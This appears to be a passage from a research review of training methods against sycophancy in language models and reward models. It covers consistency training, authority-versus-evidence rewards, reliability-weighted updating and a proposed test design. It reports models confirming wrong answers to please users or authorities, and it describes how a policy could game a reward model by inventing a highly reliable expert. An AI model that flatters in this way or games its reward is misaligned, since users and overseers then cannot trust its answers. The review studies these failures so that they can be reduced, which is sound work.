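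Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help either. In one example, Gemma worked out that a patient's urine would be low in bicarbonate but still chose the physician's option, which listed bicarbonate as high. A reward model gives a score without writing any reasoning, so it has even less opportunity to catch such a mistake.

### When the answer without the cue is already biased

Consistency training treats the model's answer without the cue as the standard. To study what happens when that standard is bad, Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on arithmetic conversations in which a user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The resulting models also tended to confirm wrong answers.

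Consistency training made this worse, raising the rate of confirming wrong answers by an average of 18.8 points with ACT and 10.0 points with BCT. ACT reduced the rate in only 10% of 20 runs. BCT reduced it in 35%, so its average increase could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the increases to the models' answers to neutral prompts, which often already contained the sycophantic behaviour that training then reinforced.

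Ordinary preference training seems to offer some protection. Across methods that train a model on its own labels, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in base Llama models but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions. Sycophancy also rose when an outside reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, was used to choose the training answers, even though it was one of the two reward models least affected by authority cues in JudgeBiasBench.

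Africa and Mani also tested a spurious feature directly. They trained models on restaurant reviews in which mentioning the ambiance correlated with certain ratings, then reversed the correlation. Methods based on self-generated labels changed the error rate by less than four points on average. ACT raised it by 9.5 points and BCT lowered it by 13.2, but neither effect was consistent across runs.

Paired training of a reward model has a similar weakness. If the supposedly clean version of an answer already cites a professor, both versions contain that citation, so penalising the difference between their scores does not reduce the citation's weight.

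### Setting authority against evidence

In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) varied authority and evidence separately. For each question, they wrote two passages of evidence, $C$ and $C'$, that supported opposite conclusions. They paired each passage with the same opinion $o$, attributed to sources at three levels of authority. The authority therefore agreed with the evidence in half of the training prompts, so the design is balanced with respect to the evidence.

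Their reward compares a response $y$ with $b$, the model's own answer to the same question and evidence when no authority is present. A separate language model estimates the probability that one text entails or contradicts another. The reward has five terms:

- Pressure resistance, $R_p$, is 1 minus the probability that $y$ contradicts $b$.
- Context fidelity, $R_c$, is the probability that $b$ entails $y$.
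- Position consistency, $R_{pos}$, applies only when the evidence opposes the authority. It is the probability that $b$ entails $y$ minus the probability that $b$ contradicts $y$.
- The agreement penalty, $R_g$, is the probability that $o$ entails $y$, plus 1 if the response hedges.
- Factual correctness, $R_q$, applies to mathematics and physics and has the same formula as $R_c$.

For factual questions, with a fixed weight $w$ for each term, the total is

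$$R = w_p R_p + w_c R_c + w_{pos} R_{pos} + w_q R_q - w_g R_g$$

On matters of opinion, the weight $w_q$ moves to $R_p$. $R_q$ has the same formula as $R_c$, so it gives extra weight to the model's own earlier answer and does not check facts independently.

Two of these terms favour opposing the authority. The agreement penalty applies even when the evidence supports $o$, and the position bonus applies only when the evidence doesn't support $o$. This resembles the lopsided reward in Epistemic Independence Training.

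The results show no sign that the models learned to oppose authorities. On opinion questions, Llama-3.1 kept its position in 97.3% of cases when the authority agreed with the evidence, up from 94.1%, and in 95.8% when the authority and the evidence conflicted, up from 89.7%. Across seven models, the average rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on opinion questions. If a model had learned to contradict authorities, it should have kept its position less often when the authority agreed with the evidence.

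Removing one term at a time mostly damaged the behaviour that the term was meant to encourage. Without $R_p$, Llama's answers shifted about five times as much between low and high pressure. Without $R_{pos}$, its answers to the two opposing passages became much more alike.

The training partly carried over to new cues. When a user suggested a wrong answer in SycophancyEval, an outside benchmark, the rate of sycophantic answers fell by 16 to 17 points in all five models tested but stayed above 50%. Resistance also improved on prompts that mentioned an authority as part of a story, such as a question about what "my doctor told me", but not when users expressed emotional investment in an opinion.

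The size of these effects is uncertain because some of the reported numbers can't be right. After training, Llama-3.1 has identical values on all four main measures for factual and opinion questions. A measure defined as an average of probabilities, which can't be negative, is reported as −0.78 after the first stage of training.

### Learning when to accept a correction

Training a model to resist bad advice is easy if it may also reject good advice. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, generated dialogues between two models and scored each turn by whether it was correct and how many correct answers followed from it. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring turns, using dialogues that called for resistance, acceptance or an equal mix of both.

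Resistance training lowered the rate at which Llama-3.1-70B adopted misinformation from 61% to 15%, mixed training lowered it to 23%, and training on acceptance alone raised it to 86%. But resistance training also cut the model's average accuracy on trivia questions from 73% to 44% before anyone challenged its answers, with very large differences between runs. Mixed training kept accuracy at 73%, even after a user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", while the original model's accuracy fell to 40% after that reply.

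In another test, half of the challenges were right and half were wrong. Mixed training raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9%. A model that always or never changed its answer would score 50%, so the original models could not usefully tell right challenges from wrong ones. The trained models switched when they found the proposed answer more plausible than their own. They had learned to compare the content of the two answers rather than to ignore or trust the other speaker.

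*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested challenges with and without evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, training Llama-3.1-8B to withstand challenges without evidence reduced unjustified changes by 33 points, but it also reduced justified corrections by 49 to 54 points. On questions about little-known entities, however, the same kind of training reduced unjustified changes by 42 points and slightly increased corrections. Training models both to withstand empty challenges and to accept justified corrections helped, but some trade-offs remained in every model.

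All four models also corrected fewer mistakes when the same passage of evidence appeared as the user's own claim instead of as a "reference note".

Part of the difficulty seems to be that models use some of the same weights to defer to users and to reliable sources. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, researchers set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two small models, choosing them only for their role in deferring to users. The models then deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from experts, reference works and tools. When the researchers selected weights for their role in deferring to reliable sources, about a third were the same.

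Gupta and colleagues tried to make BCT selective by changing its targets. One variant raised the odds of the suggested option as if suggestions were right 80% of the time. With four options, that multiplies the suggested option's odds relative to each alternative by $0.8/(0.2/3) = 12$. Another variant used the answer key to keep or correct the model's own answers. In both variants, the models' resistance to wrong cues and their use of correct cues either both weakened or both persisted. Nothing in the prompts distinguished good suggestions from bad ones, so the model had no basis for being selective on questions it could not answer.

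Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, supplied such a basis by stating how reliable each source was. Suppose a model is confident in its answer with probability $p$, and a source that is right with probability $r$ asserts the only alternative. The odds in favour of the original answer become

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-r}{r}$$

These odds are below 1 exactly when $r > p$, so the model should switch only if the source is more reliable than its own judgement.

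Training that rewarded updating regardless of the source's reliability could not teach this rule. As this training was weighted more heavily, correct updates in response to a reliable source rose from 0% to 97%, but rejections of a source no better than a coin toss fell from 85% to zero. Preference training on examples that covered many combinations of $r$ and $p$ did much better. Qwen2.5-7B's decisions matched the rule 84% of the time, up from 64%, and when the model was more confident, it took a more reliable source to change its answer. Training the model to imitate the correct responses produced only a 50% match.

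The trained model also gave more weight to a source's stated accuracy than to its prestige. When a senior expert with a stated accuracy of 50% disagreed with it, the model kept its answer 85% of the time, up from 44% before training. This is the clearest example of a model that weighs endorsements, but it relied on the accuracy that sources claimed for themselves. When an independent audit contradicted the claim, the model followed the audit 25% of the time, down from 46% before training. A policy could exploit such a reward model by inventing an expert and writing that the expert is right 95% of the time.

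### A test that separates the three

Sycophancy benchmarks that count changed answers are of limited use here because a changed answer can be a valid correction. *FIGS* (2026) found that 9 of the 40 answers flagged by one such benchmark were valid corrections. Testing each question with both a right and a wrong hint is better. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) did this with 500 mathematics problems, and its best method never followed a wrong hint and accepted 88% of valid ones. But a model that ignored every hint and solved 88% of the problems itself would agree with just as many valid hints, so each problem also needs to be tested without a hint.

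For a reward model, each pair of answers with a verified label would appear in several versions: with an endorsement on the correct answer, on the wrong answer, and on neither. Where there is no endorsement, a neutral sentence of similar length would take its place, because any added text can change a score. The basic measurement is the effect on a single answer:

$$e(y) = r(x, y_{\text{endorsed}}) - r(x, y_{\text{neutral}})$$

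Averaging $e$ separately over correct and wrong answers would distinguish the three outcomes directly. Both averages are zero if the model ignores endorsements, positive but smaller than before training if it discounts them, and negative if it opposes them. A positive average for correct answers and a negative one for wrong answers would suggest that the endorsement prompts the model to check the content.

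Verdicts are less informative than scores, and they depend on how hard the content is to judge. The table applies the running example's scoring rule to content signals that are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time, which have weights of 0.20, 1.10 and 2.94. Each cell gives accuracy when the endorsement is right, absent and wrong, in that order.

| Treatment of the endorsement | Hard content (55%) | Medium content (75%) | Easy content (95%) |
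|---|---|---|---|
| Defers, $v = 1.73$ | 100 / 55 / 0 | 100 / 75 / 0 | 95 / 95 / 95 |
| Discounts, $v = 0.5$ | 100 / 55 / 0 | 75 / 75 / 75 | 95 / 95 / 95 |
| Ignores, $v = 0$ | 55 / 55 / 55 | 75 / 75 / 75 | 95 / 95 / 95 |
| Opposes, $v = -0.5$ | 0 / 55 / 100 | 75 / 75 / 75 | 95 / 95 / 95 |

Real models would show smoother changes, but the easy column shows how a test can miss every difference between the models. If the test used hard content and only wrong endorsements, the opposing model would score highest, with a perfect score.

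Some endorsements should state the source's track record. If the model ignores endorsements, their effect would be zero at every level of reliability, and if it applies a flat discount, the effect would be positive and the same at every level. If the model weighs evidence properly, the effect should follow $\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$, where $r$ is the proportion of the time the source is right. This is 1.39 for a source that is right 80% of the time, zero at 50% and −1.39 at 20%. On the evidential view, the model is therefore correct to oppose a source with a 20% record, and only opposition to sources of unknown or good reliability counts against it. Adding a few false claims of reliability, contradicted elsewhere in the input, would test whether the model can be fooled as easily as the one trained by Yang and Yeung.

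The test should also include endorsements unlike those in training. A developer could train on endorsements from professors and physicians and test on ones from journals, regulators, invented institutions and majorities. The cue should appear in the prompt and at the beginning, middle and end of the answer, and some examples should come from real text. If the model has learned to ignore endorsements in general, the effect will be near zero in all of these cases. If it has learned only a template or a position, the effect will be near zero only on familiar examples and will stay close to its original size elsewhere, as it did for most of the consistency-trained models when the cue came after the options.

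Tests of judges should also set the same limit in every condition on how much a model may write before answering. *Room to Reconsider* found that a model's balance between caving in and correcting itself depends on this limit.

A non-significant result does not establish that a model ignores endorsements, so the developer should decide beforehand how large an effect is tolerable, for example 0.1 points. If the effect varies between answers with a standard deviation of one point, about 400 answers are enough to estimate the average effect to within 0.1 points. Each kind of endorser needs its own 400 or so answers, because excessive trust in physicians and a penalty on bloggers could cancel out to an average of zero.
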